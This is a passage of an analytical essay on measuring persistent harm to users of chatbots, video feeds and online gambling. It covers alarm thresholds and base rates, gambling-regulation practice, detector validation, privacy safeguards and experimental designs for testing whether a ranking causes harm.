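OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The newsletter Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users at the time, this meant 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. Some people belong to more than one group.

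These weekly rates count users, which is better than counting conversations, but they can't show how many people stay attached from one week to the next. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the share of flagged users who are flagged again the following week. The rates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people in a crisis may turn to it for help.

Any one message contains little of the evidence. Signs of heightened attachment appeared in 0.03% of all messages. If attached users wrote as many messages each as other users, one in five of their messages would have to contain such signs. If they wrote ten times as many, one in fifty would.

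OpenAI also reported that an update to its model had cut unsatisfactory replies about emotional reliance by about 80%. Its tests of emotional reliance grade the chatbot's replies, not the user's condition, and a user can remain just as dependent on the chatbot even if every reply meets the guidelines. The standard for a good reply is also uncertain, because the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

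The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, still used the figure of 0.15% for emotional attachment. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gave no new rates but described a way to link conversations. A model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses when a later conversation raises a serious concern. In the company's tests on difficult cases, the summaries improved the rate of safe replies by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI uses them only for those dangers, so they don't yet cover a user who is becoming steadily more dependent.

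### Following a user across conversations

The summaries show that monitoring across conversations is practical. Two hypothetical users, each with six worrying conversations in eight weeks, illustrate what it would add. One is a woman whose father dies in the second week, and the other is a man who suspects his colleagues of spying on him.

| Worrying conversations in week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
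|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Man | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A system that rates each conversation separately treats these users alike, or ranks the woman as more urgent because four of her conversations came in one week. If recovery requires two weeks without a concerning conversation, she has had one difficult spell of two weeks, and the chatbot may have comforted her during it. The man's spell has lasted seven weeks and hasn't ended. If he also said in weeks four and six that he would stop asking about his colleagues, but asked again the next night both times, his case meets much of the definition of a persistent harm pattern.

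A company could detect this from a short weekly record for each user, without keeping extra copies of what anyone wrote:

| What to store each week | Change to look for |
|---|---|
| Days and hours of use, including use during the person's normal sleeping hours | A rise above the person's own usual level that lasts |
| Goodbyes, time until the last message, and stated plans to cut down | Repeated returns soon after the user meant to stop |
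| Highest ratings for false beliefs, handed-over decisions, reliance and distress | The same problem in separate conversations, or its spread from one part of life to others |
| Share of the chatbot's replies that endorse a doubtful belief or claim a special bond | A rise that goes with the user's own ratings |
| Mentions of sleep, work or friends that the user has given up | Losses that add up over weeks |
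| Answers to an occasional question about whether the user wants to use the chatbot less | The same wish in month after month |

The row on losses draws on *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' accounts of companion chatbots. The study assesses dependence by "what became secondary to it" rather than by frequency of use. For example, two teenagers may both chat for two hours a day, but only one may have quit a football team to do so.

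The record should show the share of each user's conversations that were flagged, as well as the number. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations, someone who has 30 a week has a 26% chance of at least one false flag in any given week, so heavy users would accumulate false flags just by using the service often. The company also needs to check the record against interviews with a random sample of users, including satisfied heavy users and people it never flagged.

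Such a record would be highly sensitive. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) cites research showing that people underestimate the risks of emotional disclosures compared with financial ones. Many also wrongly believe that medical privacy law protects what they tell a chatbot. A marketing team could use the record to find the people least able to stop using the chatbot.

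The company can avoid much of the risk by keeping the measurement of persistence separate from efforts to help individuals. To estimate how long harmful states last, it needs only one yes-or-no record per user per week, stored under a random identifier and deleted after, say, six months. It could publish the results without letting anyone look up a particular person.

Helping someone requires a fuller record that the company can connect to an account. The user should be able to see, correct and delete it, and the company should bar its use for advertising, personalisation or raising engagement. The company should keep the record only briefly and store ratings instead of quotations. Written notes can contain important errors, and OpenAI's safety summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Making the full record optional would protect privacy best but would probably miss some of the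 people in most trouble. A reasonable compromise is to make the record optional for detecting reliance on the chatbot and keep automatic monitoring for immediate danger to life.

### The case for letting people rely on a chatbot

Some people will object to any such monitoring, with good reason. People rely on friends, priests and diaries without a company rating their attachment. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else is often reasonable, and that losing a skill doesn't always mean losing power. In their terms, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off. For an isolated or disabled person, a companion chatbot may be one of very few sources of company, and telling them to see more of their friends could be useless or cruel.

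Nguyen and colleagues also object that labelling a pattern "overreliance" can impose someone's view of how people should seek comfort. The definition of satisfied heavy use partly addresses this objection, because it covers a woman who talks to an AI companion every night, sleeps well, sees her family and is glad of the conversations.

Intervening can also do harm. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. When an update made it colder and more distant, the user felt rejected and grieved for it, despite knowing it was not human, and then left altogether. A company that wants to reduce dependence on its chatbot should therefore warn people before changing the chatbot's manner, and should not withdraw warmth from someone in response to a flag.

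The evidence a company needs should depend on what it plans to do, as Nguyen and colleagues argue. If a user repeatedly hands decisions over to the chatbot, that might justify having it ask for the user's own view before giving advice, since asking unnecessarily does little harm. Restricting access or contacting a third party can do serious damage if the detector is wrong, and an automatic rating alone should never be enough for either.

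The hardest case is a man who is content with his AI companion and has gradually stopped seeing everyone else. He doesn't want to quit, so there are no failed attempts to record, and his contentment may partly reflect the loss of those relationships. A company can't tell from his messages whether he has found something that suits him or given up. It can ask him every few months whether he would like more contact with other people, and offer help if he says yes. If he says no, and he is sleeping, eating and managing his affairs, it should leave him alone.

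## Setting alarm thresholds when few users are affected

A company has to decide how strong the evidence must be before it prompts, contacts or restricts a user. Harmed users are usually a small minority, so alarms about individuals are much less reliable than the detector's accuracy suggests.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the invented app has a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Each week it flags 80% of the 10,000 harmed users, or 8,000 people. It also flags 5% of the 990,000 unharmed users, or 49,500. Of the 57,500 people it flags, 13.9% are harmed.

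Most of the detector's flags are wrong because unharmed users outnumber harmed ones by 99 to one, so even a small error rate among the unharmed produces more flags than a high success rate among the harmed. If 16% of users were harmed, about 75% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Roughly 16% of people who play online casino games or slots have a gambling problem, according to Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues (2025) in *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling*.

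Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of such a detector. This one classifies 94.9% of the app's users correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 99% of them. Ghaharian and colleagues quote gambling companies and their suppliers claiming accuracies of over 80%, 87% and over 90%. These figures mean little unless readers know how many of the customers had a problem.

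### Requiring a second flag

An obvious way to reduce false alarms is to wait until the detector has flagged someone two weeks in a row. If its errors in the two weeks are independent, and the same 10,000 users are harmed in both, the share of unharmed users flagged falls from 5% to 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), while the share of harmed users flagged falls only from 80% to 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

However, errors about the same user are seldom independent from week to week. A nurse who works nights looks like someone who can't stop using their phone, and will look the same next week. Suppose that half of the unharmed users and 90% of the harmed users flagged in one week are flagged again the next.

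| Rule | Harmed users flagged | Unharmed users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 8,000 | 49,500 | 13.9% |
| Two flags, independent errors | 6,400 | 2,475 | 72.1% |
| Two flags, errors that tend to repeat | 7,200 | 24,750 | 22.5% |

The real gain is probably closer to the third row than the second. A company can check this by counting how many users it flags twice and interviewing a sample of them. Adding a second signal that fails for different reasons usually helps more than repeating the first. The nurse's hours will trigger a late-night rule every week, but she is unlikely to say every week that she wishes she had stopped earlier.

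Waiting for a second flag also delays help by about 11 days. With independent errors, the detector takes 1.25 weeks on average to flag a harmed user once and 2.8 weeks to do so twice in a row. In the slow version of the app, where harmful states last ten weeks on average, that delay may be acceptable. In the fast version, about half the harmed users recover each week, so many would be better before the company acted. The delay spares them an unnecessary message, but it also means the company can do little for people whose bad spells are short and severe.

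### Alarms about the system

A company can use alarms to decide when to intervene with a particular user, or to detect that harm has become more common among users as a whole, perhaps after a change to the ranking. The same weak detector can be much better at the second task, because errors in individual flags matter less when the company only needs to know whether the total number of flags has changed.

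If 1,000 more people entered a harmful state, the weekly number of flags would rise by 750, from 57,500 to 58,250. Chance errors in independent flags would typically move the total by only about 220. The company can also estimate how many people are harmed:

share harmed = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For the app, this gives (0.0575 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 1%. The estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 5.5% instead of 5%, the same number of flags would imply only about 3,400 harmed users. Changes in the count are more reliable than the count itself, as long as the detector stays the same.

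Real counts also vary with school holidays, exams and the news. Suppose the weekly total has a standard deviation of 750, and 1,000 extra harmed users would raise it by one standard deviation. If the company waited for a single week's total to be three standard deviations above normal, it would take 44 weeks on average to notice the harm.

A running-sum chart, usually called a CUSUM chart, is faster because it adds up small excesses:

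new sum = old sum + this week's flags − expected flags − allowance

If the result is below zero, the company resets it to zero. The allowance, normally half the change it wants to detect, stops ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. Here the expected number is 57,500 and the allowance is 375, and the chart raises an alarm when the sum passes 3,750, or five standard deviations. In this invented run, a new ranking starts in week 4:

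| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 57,300 | 58,100 | 57,400 | 58,600 | 58,300 | 57,900 | 59,000 | 58,200 | 58,900 | 58,500 |
| Running sum | 0 | 225 | 0 | 725 | 1,150 | 1,175 | 2,300 | 2,625 | 3,650 | 4,275 |

No single week looks alarming, but the sum passes the limit in week 10. With these settings, the chart takes about ten weeks on average to detect the change. If nothing has changed, it gives a false alarm about once in 18 years.

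The 18-year figure is correct only if each week's count is independent of the last. The detector flags many of the same people from week to week, so false alarms will be more frequent. The company should test the limit on old records before relying on it. It should also keep the expected count fixed. If it recalculates that count from recent weeks, a slow rise in harm will raise the expected count too, and the alarm may not go off.

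Watching many groups also causes more false alarms. If the company runs 40 such charts, for different ages, countries and features, it will get a false alarm about every 23 weeks. Raising each limit from 5 to 5.8 standard deviations reduces that to about one a year across all 40, but lengthens the average time to detect the change from ten weeks to twelve. The company should decide on the number of charts in advance, because an analyst who keeps dividing users into new groups will eventually find one that looks bad by chance.

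A system alarm requires no action against any individual. The company can review what it released in week 4, survey a random sample of users, and suspend the new ranking while it investigates. The alarm needs only weekly totals, so nobody has to identify the users counted in them.

### Matching the threshold to the response

Alarms about people require a judgement about the harm of being wrong. An action is worthwhile on average if the share of correct alarms is at least:

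cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + benefit of a correct one)

A message asking whether someone wants to stop for the night takes a few seconds of an unharmed user's time. If helping one harmed user is worth bothering nine others, the message is justified when at least 10% of alarms are correct, and a single flag is enough. Locking an account can cut someone off from friends or work. If a wrongful lock does four times as much harm as a justified one does good, at least 80% of alarms must be correct, and even two flags with independent errors are not enough.

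These percentages should apply to the weakest cases the company acts on. If the detector gives each user a score, users just above the threshold are less likely to be harmed than the average flagged user, so the 13.9% overstates the case for contacting them.

Even gentle prompts become annoying when they are frequent. If the detector's weekly errors were independent, it would flag 93% of unharmed users at least once a year. If errors tended to recur for the same users, it would bother fewer people, but the nurse would get a message about her bedtime nearly every week. Limiting prompts to one a month would avoid most of the annoyance, and she should be able to tell the app that she works nights.

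### What gambling companies have to look for

Online gambling is the longest-running practical case. Operators record every bet and deposit. *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm* (Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka, 2025) reports that at least 11 European countries have laws or principles on operators' duty to protect customers.

In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* rule requires most online operators to monitor seven kinds of indicator from the moment a customer opens an account: amount spent, patterns of spending, time spent gambling, gambling behaviour such as chasing losses, contact started by the customer, use of tools such as deposit limits, and account indicators such as failed deposits. An operator that breaks the rule risks a fine, the loss of its licence or prosecution.

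The European Committee for Standardization's voluntary standard, *Online gambling* (2025), lists nine markers of harm, which are recorded behaviours that can help identify customers at risk. Many overlap with the British list. Others are more specific, such as speed of play and cancelled withdrawals, in which a customer asks to take money out and then changes their mind. For each marker, operators that follow the standard must compare a customer's behaviour with that of other customers and with the customer's own usual behaviour. They must also consider the markers together.

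The standard sets no thresholds and prescribes no responses. It states that any limit will "inevitably yield false positives", for example because some customers are rich. According to SBC News (2026), the European Gaming and Betting Association, the trade body that proposed the standard in 2022, said its members already apply many aspects of it. However, an operator could analyse all nine markers and still set its thresholds so high that it hardly ever contacted anyone.

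Five large operators developed an earlier scheme that did have thresholds. Auer and Griffiths (2022) describe it in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*. Each of nine markers scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more out of 27 triggers one of three levels of intervention. One marker compares the previous day's deposit with the customer's average over six months.

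Auer and Griffiths report that when researchers applied the scheme to customers of the betting company bwin, fewer than 1% scored high enough for an intervention on an average day. Marionneau and colleagues describe the same result as fewer than 1% *ever* passing a threshold. But 1% a day could add up to a large share of customers over two years if different customers scored high each day. The highest scores were also strongly associated with being among the heaviest bettors, so the scheme may partly have been detecting heavy use.

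The Gambling Commission has found similar problems in its own cases. Its *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) criticises operators for setting thresholds far above what most people can afford to lose, and for identifying harm correctly but responding so slowly that it got worse. In March 2025 the Commission fined Corbett Bookmakers about £0.7 million, partly for failing to identify a customer who had staked £23,674 in 13 days as possibly at risk.

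### A ladder of responses, and a minimum number of them

The guidance matches responses to the strength of the evidence. At the lowest level, an operator might send a pop-up about spending or encourage the customer to set a limit. Stronger responses are phoning the customer, requiring them to set a limit, setting one for them or imposing a break, and, as a last resort, closing the account. Operators must skip the gentler steps if the first signs are serious enough, and must stop marketing to anyone who shows strong signs of harm. They must also act automatically on strong signs, because some of the riskiest gambling happens overnight, when staff may be away. Customers can contest an automated decision that significantly affects them, and a member of staff must then review it.

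Britain also requires gambling operators to interact with at least as large a share of their customers as the published rate of problem gambling for their products. This minimum discourages operators from setting alarm thresholds that are rarely reached, and video apps could adopt the same idea.

A minimum number of contacts doesn't guarantee that the operator contacts the right people. The invented app would have to contact at least 10,000 users. If it picked them at random from those with a single flag, it would meet the minimum but reach only about 1,390 harmed users. The Gambling Commission also expects operators to exceed the minimum and to check whether their contacts have any effect.

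### How well the published models work

Many gambling operators now use models trained on data from past customers instead of fixed scores. Training requires labels showing which of those customers had a gambling problem. Marionneau and colleagues reviewed 31 academic studies and 11 models from companies. The companies disclosed too little for anyone to assess their models. Twelve of the academic studies used questionnaire scores as labels, and five used self-exclusion, in which customers ask the operator to block them from gambling.

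Researchers often report a model's AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen problem gambler a higher score than a randomly chosen other customer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Auer and Griffiths matched the betting records of 945 online casino players to their answers on a standard questionnaire, the Problem Gambling Severity Index. The better of their two models had an AUC of 0.729, but this figure is imprecise because the test set contained only about 49 problem gamblers. The players were also not typical, since they had sought out the questionnaire in the site's "Responsible Gaming" section and 26% of them had scores indicating a probable problem.

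Heirene (2026) reports similar results for sports and race betting, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.75 from behaviour alone. Six months of records worked about as well as 30 days. Adding survey answers raised the AUCs to between 0.76 and 0.85, mainly because of two questions about how many gambling accounts people held and how satisfied they were with their gambling. A company may therefore improve its detector more by asking users questions than by keeping records of their behaviour for longer.

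The detector in the worked example is far better than these models. If the scores of harmed and unharmed users follow bell curves of equal width, 80% sensitivity with 95% specificity corresponds to an AUC of about 0.96. A model with an AUC of 0.75 and the same specificity would catch only about 24% of harmed users. On the video app, fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct.

The AUC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how many people are harmed. Marionneau and colleagues found that a measure reflecting the share of flags that are correct was relevant to 18 studies, but only 3 used one. Most models detected harm that had already happened, and those that made forecasts usually predicted no further than the next day.

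Auer and Griffiths also found that problem gamblers deposited less money over 30 days than other players (€432 on average, against €631). However, they made more deposits per session and lost about €68 per day of gambling, while the others gained about €4. Their total deposits were probably lower because many had taken breaks from gambling. A threshold on total deposits would have missed them, much as a threshold on weekly watch time would miss someone who alternates between binges and deleting the app.

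### The trouble with learning from people who ask for help

*Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2022) used data from three gambling platforms to study which behaviour precedes self-exclusion. Self-exclusion is a convenient label because every operator already records it, but only a small minority of people with gambling problems exclude themselves, and some who do so have no problem. In one study cited by Auer and Griffiths, just over half of the people who closed their accounts for six months had opened them within the previous week.

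In their data, 46% of problem gamblers had taken a break in the month before the questionnaire, compared with 12% of the others. Breaks are therefore informative, but an alarm based on them would have missed more than half of the problem gamblers, and about four in ten of the people it flagged would not have been problem gamblers.

A model trained on self-exclusion can test well while missing most harmed people. Suppose one in ten harmed customers self-excludes, and the model flags 90% of those but only 20% of the rest. Tested against self-exclusion records, it will show 90% sensitivity, but its true sensitivity to harm is 27%. More data labelled the same way won't fix this, because the labels class harmed customers who never self-exclude as unharmed, which trains the model not to flag them.

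Questionnaires avoid the worst of this, but people may answer carelessly or hide a problem from the company asking, and the score covers all of a person's gambling, including bets with other operators. Results are also hard to compare between studies. *Online Gambling Detection Systems* (Ajhari, Aji and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies, nine of them on detecting harm, and found that their datasets and protocols differed too much to compare performance directly.

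### What carries over to feeds and chatbots

Much of the method used in gambling carries over to a video app, which can compare users with their own past as well as with other people, combine several markers, cover the night as well as the day, and escalate its response gradually. Overriding one's own time limit is a reasonable counterpart to raising a deposit limit. A feed company would repeat the mistake with labels if it trained a detector on people who delete their accounts, because the detector would miss those who can't bring themselves to leave.

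The main difference between gambling and feeds is that a gambling operator knows exactly how much money a customer has lost with it, even if it doesn't know what the customer can afford. A feed company has no comparable record of lost sleep or neglected friendships. Gambling researchers also have a widely used questionnaire for labelling people, whereas feeds and chatbots have no agreed equivalent. Even with comparable data, a casino's thresholds would not transfer, because harm is probably much rarer among the users of a general video app.

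A chatbot company can use transcripts as well as usage records to detect harm, but it needs to take more care with the strongest interventions, such as closing an account. Closing a gambling account stops the user's losses on that site, but a companion chatbot may be someone's main source of comfort.

### Checking alarms against what happens later

A detector should predict an outcome that the company measures later and did not use to build the detector. Ghaharian and colleagues propose a test in which a model uses data from a gambler's first seven days to predict their questionnaire score six months later. A video app could save its detector's scores this week and, three months later, ask a random sample of users about sleep, distress and failed attempts to stop.

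The sample has to include people the detector never flagged, or the company will learn nothing about the harmed users the detector missed. When harm is rare, finding enough of these users requires a large survey. Among the app's 942,500 unflagged users, 2,000 are harmed, so a survey of 5,000 would find only about 11 of them. With so few cases, the detector's true sensitivity could be from about 68% to 89%, even if everyone answered honestly.

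Helping flagged users also makes the detector harder to validate, because if a prompt works, the user recovers and the alarm later looks false. When the response is mild, such as a prompt, the company can withhold it from a small random share of flagged users and use their outcomes to judge the detector. It would be wrong to do this when someone may be in immediate danger. The company should repeat the check regularly, since a detector may stop working as people's behaviour changes.

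### When errors fall unevenly

A detector can perform well overall but badly for one group. Age was among the most important predictors in both Auer and Griffiths's study and Heirene's, so a model may wrongly flag too many young people and miss too many older people who are in trouble.

Equal error rates don't remove every inequality. Suppose 3% of the app's 200,000 teenagers and 0.5% of its 800,000 adults are harmed, and the detector has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity for both groups.

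| Group | Harmed users flagged | Unharmed users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 4,800 | 9,700 | 33.1% |
| Adults | 3,200 | 39,800 | 7.4% |

A flag on an adult is much less likely to be correct than a flag on a teenager. The company could make adult flags more reliable by raising the threshold for adults, but it would then miss more harmed adults. If a flag only triggers a gentle prompt, it seems fairer to keep sensitivity equal for both groups, because the main injustice would be leaving one group without help. If a flag locks the user's account, the reliability of each flag matters more. In either case, the company should publish the error rates for each group.

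In *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Murch, French and Kairouz (2025) asked 107 Canadian online gamblers to judge 36 imaginary detectors. Participants considered a detector less fair if it worked worse for either older or younger people. They also cared more about finding people with problems than about avoiding false alarms. The researchers used these ratings to derive a minimum standard for real use of about 74% sensitivity and 69% specificity. Most published models did not meet it.

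Those figures can't set a threshold for a video app, although asking the people affected is a good idea. The researchers deliberately didn't tell participants how common gambling problems were. On the app, a detector that just met the standard would flag over 300,000 unharmed users each week, and only about 2.4% of its flags would be correct. Participants might have been stricter if they had known that.

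### Who sets the threshold

A company that earns money from heavy use has a reason to choose a threshold that rarely triggers an alarm. It can say it is trying to avoid false alarms, and sometimes this will be true. Marionneau and colleagues found that one gambling software supplier lets its clients decide which behaviour counts as a problem. Another supplier advertises a system that can use the same customer groupings for customer protection, promotions and retention.

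The second product shows why a company should keep its alarms out of its marketing systems, as it should a chatbot's weekly records. Better detection can also require more intrusive data collection. A gambling operator could judge losses more accurately if it knew every customer's income and debts, but many customers would reasonably refuse to share them. The European standard lets operators leave out markers that national law forbids them to collect.

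One solution is to take the choice of threshold away from the company. Ghaharian and colleagues report that Spain's gambling regulator has a legal mandate to create a single model that all licensed operators must use. That would prevent operators from choosing a lenient detector, but any mistake in the model would affect every customer in the country. A less drastic approach is to let companies build their own detectors but require them to publish the threshold, the share of users flagged each month, and the share of harmed users identified by a random survey that the detector missed. If a company flagged 0.1% of its users while its survey found that 1% were harmed, it would be missing at least nine in ten harmed users.

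## Establishing that the system is the cause and that a change helps

A detector could find every harmed user without showing why they are harmed. Suppose it flags a man whose feed is full of videos about loneliness and who feels worse every week. The feed may have made him miserable, or he may have been miserable already and looked for people who felt the same. In the second case, a different feed might not have made him any happier. His viewing history can't show which explanation is right.

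Both can be true at once, so it is more useful to ask how much of the harm would disappear under a different system. If 1.2% of the invented app's million users are in a harmful state under one ranking and 1.0% would be under another, the first ranking accounts for 2,000 of the 12,000 harmed users. No experiment can identify which users those are. The 2,000 is also a net figure, because some people may do better under the worse ranking.

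### Separating a user's choices from the recommender's

Researchers use cloned accounts to test exits, and can also use them to show how much of what someone watches comes from the recommender. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) did this for political videos, using the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them chosen because they watched far-right channels. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen, while the other three followed simple rules, such as always taking the top recommendation beside the current video.

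The accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had chosen, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. On average, the recommender had a moderating effect. In a second experiment, accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but stayed longer on the homepage.

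This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube was pulling most such viewers towards extremes in 2021 and 2022. But the method treats a person's current taste as their own, even if earlier recommendations helped to form it. It also measures what automated accounts watch, so researchers would need to study people to find out whether a ranking harms them, for example through lost sleep.

### Random assignment, and how long to wait

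A company can randomly assign users to different rankings to find out whether a ranking harms people, much as deactivation experiments randomly assign people to leave a platform. Outsiders can do this without the company's help by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders posts before they reach the screen. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to this method.

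In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Participants got either their normal feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit or one of five alternatives, which made changes such as promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news. The alternatives slightly reduced hostility between supporters of different parties, by 0.027 standard deviations, and had no detectable effect on well-being. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038), mainly when the feed added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

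The lack of an effect on well-being is only weak evidence that ranking is harmless. The team chose the alternatives mostly to reduce political hostility, and none was designed to help people stop scrolling. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants who used their phones in bed still saw the usual feed on them.

A company can run longer and larger tests on its own service. Moehring and colleagues propose that each year it should freeze the service for a random holdout group for at least 12 months and compare those users with everyone else. The comparison would cover retention, users' reports of their experiences, and measures of harm. The group should oversample minors and the heaviest 1% or 0.1% of users. It would receive only updates meant purely to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as a change to reduce suicidal thoughts.

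The slow version of the invented app shows why a year is reasonable. Suppose a new ranking raises the weekly chance of entering the harmful state from 0.1% to 0.12%. The share of users in that state will eventually rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, but only 19% of that rise will have appeared after two weeks, 72% after 12 weeks and 94% after 26. The usual test of a week or two would therefore miss most of it.

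A holdout measures the combined effect of a year's changes, which may number in the hundreds, so it can't identify which one caused harm. It also compares the current feed with last year's, so if both are equally harmful, the difference is zero. To measure the effect of personalised ranking itself, a company needs a group of users without it, such as the one Twitter kept for years. The comparison can also mislead if engineers stop retraining the holdout group's models, because that group's feed deteriorates and the current version looks good beside it.

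People leave during long tests, and this can hide harm. Suppose a new ranking makes 100 of 1,000 users miserable, and 60 of them quit. Only 4.3% of the 940 who remain are miserable, although the ranking made 10% of the original group miserable. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) describes a related problem, in which tests run soon after a change of algorithm are a biased guide to its long-run performance because the mix of users is still shifting. The company should therefore survey everyone it originally assigned to the test, including those who have left.

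Sometimes a company can't easily give different versions to individuals, for example when a feature works only if friends share it. It can instead launch the change in different regions at different times, in random order, and check whether harm rises after each launch. Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges gave researchers an unplanned version of this design. The comparison can mislead if something else, such as an exam period, coincides with the early launches. With only a dozen regions, ordinary differences between them can hide a small effect.

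Another option is to switch all users back and forth between two versions. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, point out that a shopper may see a product under one version and buy it under the other. Persistent harm also carries over, and it does so for longer. In the slow version of the app, 81% of the people in a harmful state on the day of a switch would still be in it two weeks later, so harm that began under one version would be attributed to the other.

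### Effects that pass between users

All these comparisons assume that one group's version doesn't affect the other group, but on a social platform it often does. A user whose new feed contains fewer angry posts will share fewer of them, so friends in the comparison group see fewer too. The groups also affect each other through the ranking model. *BAFF* (2026), a paper on tests of advertising systems, reports that companies normally train both versions on data from all users, so each version learns from people using the other.

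*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in a large commercial recommender that assigned whole countries either to the existing version or to one that promoted recently published items. Among the countries that kept the existing version, those whose viewing overlapped more with the treated countries engaged more with the promoted items.

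Such spillovers can make a real effect much harder to detect. Suppose a safer ranking would cut the share of harmed users from 1.2% to 1.0% if everyone had it. If spillovers move each group a quarter of the way towards the other, the test will show 1.15% against 1.05%. The company will see half the true benefit and need four times as many users to detect it.

Spillovers can make the worse algorithm look better. Li and colleagues prove this for algorithms that stick too closely to what has worked before. Such an algorithm does badly alone because it seldom tries other things people might like, but in a shared test it benefits from data the other algorithm gathers by trying new things. They suggest moving users to the apparent winner in stages. If overall results get worse as more people receive it, it is probably the worse algorithm.

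Training each version only on its own users' data removes this bias but gives both models less data, which may harm the smaller group's model more. Assigning clusters of similar users together reduces spillovers without discarding data, as long as the clusters are separate. Neither remedy shows what would happen if everyone got the change. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) notes that creators respond to the version with most of the traffic. For example, people who make extreme dieting videos have little reason to stop if only 1% of viewers no longer see those videos.

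### How an average hides a harmed minority

Suppose a new ranking lowers the well-being of 1% of users by one standard deviation and raises everyone else's by 0.01. The average change is:

0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 0.01 = −0.0001

A company would need about 1.6 billion users in each group to reliably detect a change this small, and anyone who saw the result would call it negligible. Yet 10,000 of the app's users would have suffered a loss nearly four times as large as the average benefit of psychological treatment for well-being.

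Counting the people who are doing badly works better. If well-being follows a bell curve, 2.28% of users start out more than two standard deviations below the average, and the new ranking raises that share to 2.36%. Detecting the rise still takes about 515,000 users per group, but that is 3,000 times fewer.

The company can do far better by running the test on the people most likely to be affected. Suppose the 1% are the app's 10,000 harmed users, and the company tests only people its detector has flagged. Only 13.9% of flagged users are harmed, but the average change across all flagged users is −0.13, which a test with about 920 people per group can detect. A detector too unreliable to justify restricting anyone's account can still be very useful for choosing participants. The company must flag people before assigning them to a ranking, because the ranking may affect who gets flagged. The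 result won't cover harmed users whom the detector misses.

When the outcome is whether someone is in a harmful state, the number of users needed per group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of users harmed under the two versions. The constant 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally harmful and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

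| Rise in the share of users harmed | Users needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1.0% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1.0% to 1.2% | 43,000 |
| 1.0% to 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.12% | 431,000 |

In the second row, the company would compare about 430 harmed users in one group with 516 in the other. The experiment by Stray and colleagues was large by academic standards, but even with two equal groups and every participant answering every survey, the smallest rise it could have reliably detected was from 1% to about 1.7%.

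These numbers also assume that the company knows exactly who is harmed. With the app's detector, which has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a rise in harm from 1.0% to 1.2% would raise the share of users flagged from 5.75% to 5.90%. Detecting that rise takes 383,000 users per group, nine times as many as if the company knew exactly who was harmed. If the company relies instead on a survey that one person in ten answers, it must invite 430,000 users per group. Either way, the test would take up most of the app's million users, and a much smaller service couldn't run it.

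Moehring and colleagues give the example of a holdout large enough to detect a one-percentage-point change. That size is sensible for measuring retention, but on this app a one-point rise in the share of users harmed would mean that the number of harmed users had doubled.

### Changes that researchers have tested

Researchers have tested several ways to make feeds less harmful, but few tests involved real people, and only the first in this table measured their well-being.

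| Change | Feed | Users | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting constructive posts or adding news | Real: Facebook, X, Reddit | 9,386 people | Well-being, experiences, political attitudes, time spent |
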